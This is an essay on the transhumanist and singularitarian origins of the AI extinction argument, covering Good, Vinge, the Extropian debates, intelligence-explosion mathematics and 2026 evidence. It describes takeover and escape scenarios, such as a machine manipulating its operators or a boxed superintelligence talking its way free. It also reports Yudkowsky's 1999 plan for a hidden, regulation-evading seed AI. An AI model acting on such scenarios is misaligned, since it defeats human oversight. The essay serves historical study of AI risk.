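# The transhumanist and singularitarian origins of the argument that AI could cause human extinction

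## The argument and the movements behind it

According to the AI extinction argument, people may build machines more capable than themselves, fail to control them, and die out or lose their place in the world as a result. AI companies and governments now discuss the argument, but many of the people who first developed its present form belonged to two small, overlapping movements of the 1990s and 2000s that hoped to build such machines. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Singularitarians, many of whom came out of transhumanism, worked to bring about the "Singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee.

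Writers put the argument in different ways. Reduced to its parts, it has five premises:

1. People can build machines that exceed them in intelligence, and the step from roughly human ability to something far beyond it may be quick.
2. Such machines will not share human aims by default. Someone would have to give them those aims, and get them right.
3. An agent much more capable than humanity, with other aims, would kill people or push them aside.
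4. That would be a loss, and not a rightful succession in which better beings take over.
5. The loss would be greater than almost any other.

Premises 1 to 3 are predictions, while 4 and 5 are value judgements. Someone who accepts every prediction can still reject the conclusion that people should prevent the outcome, for example because they regard a superior machine as humanity's worthy heir. Speed makes the danger worse because it leaves people little time to notice a mistaken aim and correct it, but the argument does not strictly require it, since a machine that overtook people over fifty years could still displace them.

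The rest of this section introduces the movements. Later sections trace these premises to the people who first argued for them, some of whom were not influenced by transhumanism.

### From Haldane to FM-2030

The wish to exceed human limits is very old. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who helped to organise the transhumanist movement, starts his account in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) with the Epic of Gilgamesh. The political theorists Bell and Taillandier start theirs, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), with two British scientists who wrote in the years after the First World War.

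In 1923 J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical genetics, published *Daedalus*, a bestselling essay that predicted abundant clean energy, pregnancies outside the womb, and the use of genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924) that, without more kindliness, technological power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another.

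The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). In Bell and Taillandier's summary, people would live in ordinary bodies for 60 to 120 years and then replace their organs with artificial parts. Eventually they would link their brains electrically into shared, nearly immortal minds. Most people would move to space colonies, which Bernal thought would spare unmodified humans from domination or genocide by the enhanced. The Earth might then become a "human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants would not realise anyone was observing them. This picture already contains much of premise 3, since far more capable beings decide what happens to ordinary people. But Bernal's superior beings were former humans, and he wanted them to exist. Both he and Haldane were socialists who hoped science would help end capitalism and rivalry between states,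 and both favoured forms of eugenics.

In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who had been the first director-general of UNESCO, titled an essay "Transhumanism". He meant the belief that the whole species could transcend itself, with "man remaining man". The essay's link to the later movement is weaker than it looks. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, points out that Huxley left technological prediction out of the essay and wrote about the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development". Huxley also doubted that people would settle space, and he thought biology set firm limits on improvement. According to More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the later transhumanists coined the term independently and found Huxley's use of it only years later.

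Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist and lecturer who renamed himself FM-2030, was much closer to them. He taught futures studies at the New School in New York in the 1960s, published a manifesto called *UpWingers* in 1973, and coordinated a small group of the same name from 1976 to 1987. He hoped for limitless solar energy, settlements in orbit and an end to death. He thought computer networks would let everyone take part in decisions directly, leaving governments with nothing to do. He used "transhuman" as shorthand for "transitional human", someone on the way to becoming posthuman, and counted plastic surgery and frequent world travel among the signs of being one. Bostrom writes that FM-2030 never satisfactorily explained why these would bring anyone closer to being posthuman.

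When FM-2030 died in 2000, the organization Alcor froze his body in the hope that future medicine could revive him. This practice, cryonics, did much to bring the movement together. According to Farman, space enthusiasts, biologists, science-fiction readers and computer scientists met through cryonics before they had a common name for what they believed.

### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

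Max More was among those who came to the movement through cryonics. Originally named Max O'Connor, he came from Bristol and was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, according to *The Tomorrow People*, an *Observer* cover story (McClellan, 1995). In 1988 he and Tom W. Bell, a fellow student at the University of Southern California who wrote as Tom Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a title they chose as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. They added an e-mail list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In 1990 More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, applying the word to philosophies of life that seek to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits.

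The Extropians wanted long or unlimited lives, greater intelligence, expansion into space and as little government as possible. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a notice to the mailing list, included artificial intelligence as only one of the institute's goals, alongside life extension, better reasoning and moving off the planet. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, by the sociologist Hughes (2002), reproduces the five principles More had settled on by the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. More used "spontaneous order" to mean the voluntary, decentralised coordination that free-market economists admire. He replaced this principle in 2000 with the milder "open society".

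The Extropians were a small group. In 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. Thousands subscribed at some point over the following years, though most never met another Extropian in person. Hughes reports an early 2002 poll of list participants in which more than 80 per cent were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Hughes was a critic from the movement's left, so his characterisations need some caution, but these figures come from the Extropians' own survey. He adds that members sometimes raised the possibility of catastrophe from new technologies, but others on the list generally dismissed it as easy to remedy or as an acceptable risk given the rewards.

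The list mattered because of its participants. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names among the list's prominent participants Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later set out the principles of singularitarianism.

Some sympathisers, especially in Europe, disliked the Extropians' politics. Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for them in early 1998, by Bostrom's account (Hughes puts it in 1997). They wanted a body open to every political view and respectable enough for universities. Pearce himself also hoped that drugs and, later, genetic engineering would abolish suffering in humans and other animals. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries and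 relied entirely on volunteers. The Extropy Institute was still operating at that time.

Extinction appears in the association's founding documents. Members began drafting the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. In it, they defended the right to enhance oneself and argued against bans on new technology, but also wrote that it would be tragic if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) went further and called working to prevent such disasters an essential part of the transhumanist agenda.

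These passages support premise 4 less than they first seem to. The Declaration mentions the loss of "intelligent life", which need not be human, and extends its concern for well-being to artificial minds. In the FAQ, Bostrom defined a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer unambiguously human, and allowed that it could be a completely synthetic artificial intelligence. He added that the word does not imply that humans have disappeared. A reader could accept all of this and still be undecided about whether a world of flourishing machines without people would be a tragedy.

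Bell and Taillandier find three shifts between the transhumanism of Haldane's day and that of More and Bostrom:

- Its politics moved from socialism to liberalism, which for them covers everything from social democracy to libertarianism.
- Its centre moved from Britain to the United States.
- Its favoured technologies, at first eugenics and genetic engineering, came to include computing and AI from the early Cold War onwards.

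They base this account on six prominent writers, two for each period, so it describes the leading texts better than it describes ordinary members, although the Extropians' poll fits the political shift well. In an earlier article, *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) found considerable variety within the liberal phase. Some transhumanists relied on the unlimited freedom of individuals to remake themselves, some trusted the market to order knowledge, and others looked to rationally adding up everyone's interests over the long term.

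The turn to computing seems the most important of these changes for the extinction argument. Haldane's and Bernal's superior beings descended from people, by breeding or by surgery, and might plausibly have inherited some human concerns. A computer program need not have human ancestors, so nobody can assume that it would share human goals, which is the starting point of Premise 2.

### The singularitarians and the meaning of "Singularity"

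Most Extropians expected a single event to radically reshape humanity's future. In the 2002 poll, only 21 per cent expected equal acceleration in every field with no such event. An Extropian writer, Mark Plus, had coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the term more narrowly, as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. A singularitarian in this sense also regards the Singularity as a natural, non-mystical event brought about by technology, and wants it for everyone.

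Yudkowsky allowed that a singularitarian could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things, provided the believer expected to die with everyone else. He hoped for what he called the Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and personality for every human being, without death. But in the edition he revised in April 2001, he accepted that this might be unattainable. Superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for their atoms, and he added that perhaps they would be right to. Premises 2 and 3 were thus already present as a possibility in a text written to recruit people to the project, while premise 4 was in doubt. Yudkowsky was by then changing his mind about how far anyone could trust such a machine to be good. In its abstract, his long technical study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* raised the question of whether a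 mind beyond the human level would be "helpful or hostile" and set out a design meant to make it benevolent.

Critics saw this as a religion. Hughes called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture" that appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action and would elevate a technically skilled elite while probably wiping out everyone else. Yudkowsky had answered an earlier draft in a January 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*. He asked whether Hughes thought the staff of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 to build such an AI, were "knitting sweaters". He also pointed out that the singularitarians' principles contradicted the charge of elitism. He was right about the texts, since his definition of a singularitarian demanded both action and a shared fate. But Hughes was writing mainly about the Extropians, whose principles demanded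 neither.

People used "Singularity" to mean different things, which was part of the trouble. In a September 2007 post for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky separated three meanings and gave each a modest and a strong form (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007).

*Accelerating change* is the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress, so more will change in a lifetime than the recent past suggests. In the strong form of the idea, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

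Yudkowsky credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with coining the term "singularity" in the *event horizon* sense. The argument is that every advance so far has come from human brains, so a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from anything before it. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being as intelligent as it is.

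The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so once technology can improve intelligence, each smarter mind helps to design the next. In the strong form of the idea, which Yudkowsky held, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before it reaches a physical limit.

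The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, is predicting what Vinge's followers think is unpredictable. The forecaster also assumes a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break.

The extinction argument depends mostly on the intelligence explosion, which supplies the "perhaps quickly" in premise 1. The argument is hard to reconcile with the strong event-horizon claim, because it predicts how a superintelligence with other aims would behave, namely that it would kill or displace people. Researchers are still developing the explosion idea in more detail. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop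 has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If that loop were strong enough by itself, AI progress could accelerate rapidly without any new hardware.

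## The intelligence explosion, from Turing and Good to the Extropians

### Machine takeover before transhumanism

The idea that machines might overtake people and then rule or replace them is more than a century older than the Extropians. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early statements of the idea. He ran the Singularity Institute at the time, and one commenter accused him of leaving out the sceptics, but he quoted many of his sources directly. When he asked for criticism written before 1993, nobody in the discussion produced any.

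In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by making their machines more powerful and self-regulating every day. He thought humans would find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages", so he proposed destroying every machine. Butler was a satirist and may not have meant the proposal literally. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human except one. Both works contain something like premise 3, but Butler expected the change to be slow, and neither work relies on machines that design better machines.

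The mathematician John von Neumann came close to describing that mechanism in 1948 and 1949, while studying automata that build other automata. He thought that automata below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler ones, while those above it could build ones more complex and capable than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive". Muehlhauser calls this a precursor of the intelligence explosion, which seems right, since von Neumann was writing about complexity rather than intelligence. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

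I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, joined the two ideas in 1959. He thought a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His argument contained premises 1, 2 and 3 in outline, 29 years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

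The better-known version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would set off the explosion by designing better machines. The first one would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

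The philosopher David Chalmers ended his quotation of the passage just before that condition, in a paper meant to interest academics in the idea (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). Good himself was keen to build the machine, and opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depended on building it early. He guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

In 1970 Good considered how people might keep control of the machine. Some had suggested standing ready to switch off the power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, propose paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people needed to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He proposed an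 association to study the matter and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Good also asked what would remain if the machines won and humans died out. The machines' society might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave this outcome a utility of zero and ranked it above many past human societies, in which most people had lived in misery and whose utility he thought was negative. So although Good wanted safeguards, his valuation only partly supports premise 4.

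### Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence

The text that the Extropians argued over most was a paper for a 1993 symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. In it, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
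- Interfaces link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast of about thirty years mostly on its steady improvement.

Vinge argued for a rapid transition by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can test the alternatives on living creatures. Humans can test alternatives in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and that those minds could also work on creating still more intelligent ones. Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague John von Neumann had spoken of technological progress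 approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

He did not think people could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Muehlhauser records that a writer named Cade had made much the same argument in 1966. Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior intelligence would come to dominate the world, so some nation would eventually build one.

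Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, hoped that people could confine superhuman machines and inspect their results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and over several such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions. The prisoner in his example is only a fast human, which he called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" might differ from people as people differ from dogs, and a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably not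 arrive at any human insight.

In his abstract, Vinge predicted the end of "the human era", which need not mean that everyone dies. In the body of the paper he called physical extinction one possibility and added that it might not be the scariest. Superhuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some only for signal processing, much as people find uses for animals. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he admitted in the closing pages that he could not show this. Amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. Even in the best case, where humans become their own successors, he thought a mind that grew for long enough would have little fellow-feeling left for the person it had once been.

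The paper contains arguments for premise 1 and for part of premise 3, since it explains why people could not keep control. It contains much less support for premise 2. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, but he did not explain what goals it would have.

### How the doubling times add up

Good and Vinge made their case in words, and according to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff turned it into a calculation about speed in 1985. Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of the calculation in 1996, when he was 17. In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" and said that the interim meaning of life was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

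The essay begins with a familiar trend and rewords it twice. Computing speed doubles every two years. It doubles every two years of work. It doubles every two *subjective* years of work. The third wording changes everything, because it supposes that the researchers are programs running on the computers they are improving. Once their speed has doubled, they get through two years of work in one calendar year, and their speed doubles again. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

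2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the model has speed rising without limit before the end of the fourth year. In general, if the first doubling takes *T* years and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before it, the total is

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + *Tr*³ + … = *T*/(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1.

Yudkowsky's version has *T* = 2 and *r* = 0.5. Changing *r* and leaving everything else alone gives very different futures:

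| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to become about 1,000 times faster | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 34 hours | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | about 9 months | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 4.7 years | 32 years | never |

When *r* is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and their sum grows without limit, so speed keeps rising but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

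The value of *r* depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If each one needs *w* times as much work as the one before, and the researchers are working twice as fast, it takes *w*/2 times as long, so *r* = *w*/2. Yudkowsky assumed that *w* = 1, so the hundredth doubling takes no more work than the first. If the work also doubles each time, *r* is 1 and the explosion becomes the ordinary exponential growth that computing already had. The conclusion therefore rests on an assumption about how quickly research gets harder, which the speed of computers cannot settle.

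Growth could not literally become infinite. With *r* at 0.5, the twenty-first doubling would have to take about a minute, which is too little time to design and manufacture a new chip. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them, so the process could still go far beyond human ability before it stopped. An *r* of 1 would not guarantee safety either, since a thousandfold gain in twenty years would be an enormous change for people to adapt to.

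An equation makes the same point without separate steps. Let *I* stand for the ability of the machines doing the research, and suppose it grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*

The exponent *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. With *I* starting at 1 and time measured in units that keep the formula simple, there are three cases.

- **Below 1.** Growth continues but falls further and further behind an exponential curve. For *k* = 1/2 the solution is (1 + *t*/2)², which has reached 36 at *t* = 10.
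- **At 1.** Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. The solution is *e*^*t*, which has reached about 22,000 at *t* = 10.
- **Above 1.** Ability becomes infinite at a finite time, *t* = 1/(*k* − 1). For *k* = 2 the solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which blows up at *t* = 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *k*) times as long as the one before it, so Yudkowsky's series corresponds to *k* = 2, and a series with *r* = 0.9 corresponds to a *k* of about 1.15. All three cases involve positive feedback, since more able machines always improve faster in absolute terms. Establishing an explosion in this mathematical sense therefore requires showing that AI's help in improving AI grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

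Chalmers found the same weak point in the argument about intelligence, which he kept separate from the one about speed. It depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10 per cent increase yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations there were. But the thesis need not hold forever. At 10 per cent a generation, 49 generations would produce a hundredfold increase, and the argument would still hold if progress stopped there.

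He thought the most promising way to resist the argument was perhaps to deny proportionality, but he did not expect proportionality to fail. He considered disasters and deliberate decisions more serious obstacles, since either could stop people, or the machines themselves, from using their abilities to build the next generation.

### The 1998 debate among the Extropians

Several Extropians had seen the difficulty long before. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and the participants debated the idea on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

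Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world beyond recognition within a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of their arrival. As far as Hanson could tell, the argument for Vinge's timing was that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected that growth had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while the processors, human brains, had not become any faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of growth.

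The programmer Hal Finney answered Hanson the same day. He suggested that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter yet. If they matched human problem-solving methods and their combined power grew to thousands, millions and then billions of times that of humanity, the ability to solve problems might plausibly grow by a similar factor. Hanson granted that this was a reasonable way to think about growth. But he said that at its existing growth rate, computing power would double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario. Finney also expected new ideas to leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this was nothing new, since there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice (Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998)).

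In his replies to the invited comments, Vinge conceded a good deal. He wrote that he did not mean anything would become infinite. Max More had doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, or that it would then change everything within weeks. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he described in some detail how it might never happen. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", software's effectiveness would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand times today's hardware power to a million times would then just double software's effectiveness.

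Computer chess looks like an example of this. According to a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the rating of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. This is less damaging to the argument than it seems, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, whether the players are beginners or champions, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating any fixed opponent improve exponentially. Chalmers notes that an intelligence explosion on one scale of intelligence may not be one on another. The argument depends on how much each gain helps in building the next system, which a chess rating does not measure.

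On the list, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past progress. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff", an extremely fast transition, and the second most likely was that software would prove too complex and there would be no Singularity. Hanson gave up trying to get a more definite position from him. He complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about speed, and that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans (Finney and colleagues).

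Yudkowsky partly agreed with the complaint. In *Re: Singularity*, a message of 11 September, Hanson quoted him as writing that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract, and that a debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. Hanson therefore turned to the one specific model he had found, the doubling times in Yudkowsky's essay, and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He then tested two readings of it:

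- If the pace of hardware progress depends on the total thinking power of humanity, then it should have risen with population. The number of people had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match.
- If the pace depends on the thinking power devoted to hardware research, then doubling the number of researchers should halve the doubling time. Hanson did not believe that anyone expected this.

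Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was implausible, because nothing justified assuming that the old doubling time would continue forever. But he called it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Once technology can enhance intelligence, he argued, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and such feedback tends toward extremes. He estimated that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first transhuman intelligence. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that such a feedback loop already existed, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He asked whether closing the loop would make growth "explosive, as opposed to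 exponential" and saw no reason why it should.

In the terms used above, Sullivan was asking whether *k* exceeds 1, and nobody on the list had an answer. Yudkowsky was right that the feedback is real, and he gave a reason to expect acceleration, but he did not estimate how strong it would be. Hanson's historical evidence was better, but it all came from a period when machines helped people think and did not replace them. By 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the 1996 essay as obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

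In 1998, Finney objected to the common comparison of people facing posthumans with insects facing people, which was supposed to show that nobody could predict anything about superior minds. He observed that insects manage quite well. A butterfly that avoids large animals has a crude but useful model of humans as a threat. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, which is all that premise 3 requires. Vinge wrote the same year that a slow takeoff would be "ever so much safer". He feared a fast one during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win outright, and both taking greater and greater chances in the final hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

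### The 2008 debate about a local takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject ten years later, in a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. By then the main question was whether the explosion would be local. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected any acceleration to spread through the economy, as it had with farming and industry, because innovators copy, buy and sell one another's improvements.

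To show how much the local version requires, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that claimed to have found tools for improving its own tools. If the claim were true, the company's costs would eventually fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky each considered what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains. He accepted that ordinary companies with ordinary tools do not grow explosively, but argued that a mind able to redesign itself would be different.

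Yudkowsky had also become more careful about Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how the pace would change if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018. He guessed that it would hardly change, with a doubling every seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen, because the engineers were not held back by a lack of computing power. This is close to Hanson's objection of 1998. Yudkowsky concluded only that the feedback loop was weak while humans did most of the thinking, and he expected it to become strong once machines did the thinking themselves.

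The dispute matters to the extinction argument because it affects who could resist an AI system with mistaken aims. After a local takeoff, that system would face no rival of comparable power. If many companies and countries advanced together, people could use some AI systems to check others and would have more chances to notice mistakes. People could still be displaced, but more gradually, through competition between many systems.

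### AI in AI research by late 2026

For most of this history, nobody could test the premise because machines did very little AI research. They now do a good deal of it, and early results do not show an intelligence explosion.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but an internal index of its models' capability kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

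But a few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported his comments in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements are compatible. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may contribute a large and growing share of the work and still only keep progress at its old pace, which is the case where *r* equals 1. The pace may also have changed within those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely. The October report is the better evidence on the question of an explosion, because it was about the rate of progress, and a factor can be major without changing the rate. But a steady rise on one index has the same weakness as a steady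 rise in chess ratings, since nobody knows how much each point adds to the ability to build the next model.

The need for human involvement may explain much of the result. If people must still do a fifth of the work at their own speed, the whole process can never run more than five times as fast, even if machines finish the rest instantly. The 88 per cent figure measures the share of code changes that involve a person, not the share of the work people do, so it does not give this limit for Google DeepMind. It does show that researchers like those in Yudkowsky's model, who run entirely on the machines they improve, have not yet replaced people there.

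Research also takes more than programming. Chalmers suggested that programming ability, for one, might amplify itself, since better programmers can write better programmers, but he warned that other abilities would explode with it only if they were linked to it. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that programming ability is linked more closely to some research skills than to others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the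 time. The estimate for people was 77 per cent, and guessing would give 50. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

Machines therefore seem to improve fastest at tasks where they can measure success, and much less at deciding what is worth trying. The software loop that Forethought describes requires both kinds of work. If people still have to choose between research directions, and do so slowly, even very large gains in coding would shorten each round of improvement only a little.

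## How singularitarians stopped trusting superintelligence to be good

A rapid intelligence explosion threatens people only if the resulting machine has goals that would harm them (premise 2) and the power to achieve those goals (premise 3). I. J. Good had warned in 1970 that people would need to watch the machine's "motivation". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the singularitarians' principles, at first saw little need for this because he expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to be good. He later did more than almost anyone to spread the view that a machine could be superintelligent without being good.

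He argued in public throughout, so documents survive from nearly every stage of the change. He also described it in a series of essays in 2008, but these are recollections written to teach a lesson about reasoning, and they sometimes differ from the older documents.

### A plan to build superintelligence by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how a small group might bring about the Singularity. The central project was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent and better at redesigning itself each time. Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010 for finishing it, and preferably 2005. He thought nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, chiefly through war, so AI had to come first.

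He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity forever. He wrote that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". In case nanotechnology arrived before AI, he suggested building survival stations in space, because somebody would eventually write an AI as long as any intelligent life remained.

In the plan, he also advised supporters to prepare to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they passed. He told them to keep copies of their work in several countries, to be ready to move the project to Australia or even China, and to bear in mind that they might have to go underground. He wanted engineers to settle the deepest questions about the AI, including its goals, without interference from governments, voters or the project's own board.

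Yudkowsky hoped that the group would rent a supercomputer without attracting attention, and that the AI would improve itself well past human ability. It would develop molecular machines, probably within days, using a small laboratory in the group's basement. These machines would multiply unnoticed around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons, stop riots and protect "the newborn Mind" from humanity, after which death would end.

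This story presents premise 3 as good news. One machine becomes more powerful than every government within weeks and hides this until nobody can resist. Yudkowsky kept most of the story in his later warnings and changed only the machine's goals.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of the 2008 essays, he recalled assuming that every step towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". This is too harsh on his younger self, because the edition of the plan that he last revised in April 2001 warned that widespread everyday use of AI could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. It also called for a safe goal system, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need, before the final stage. But he did not let these worries slow the schedule.

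### The argument that a superintelligence would do right

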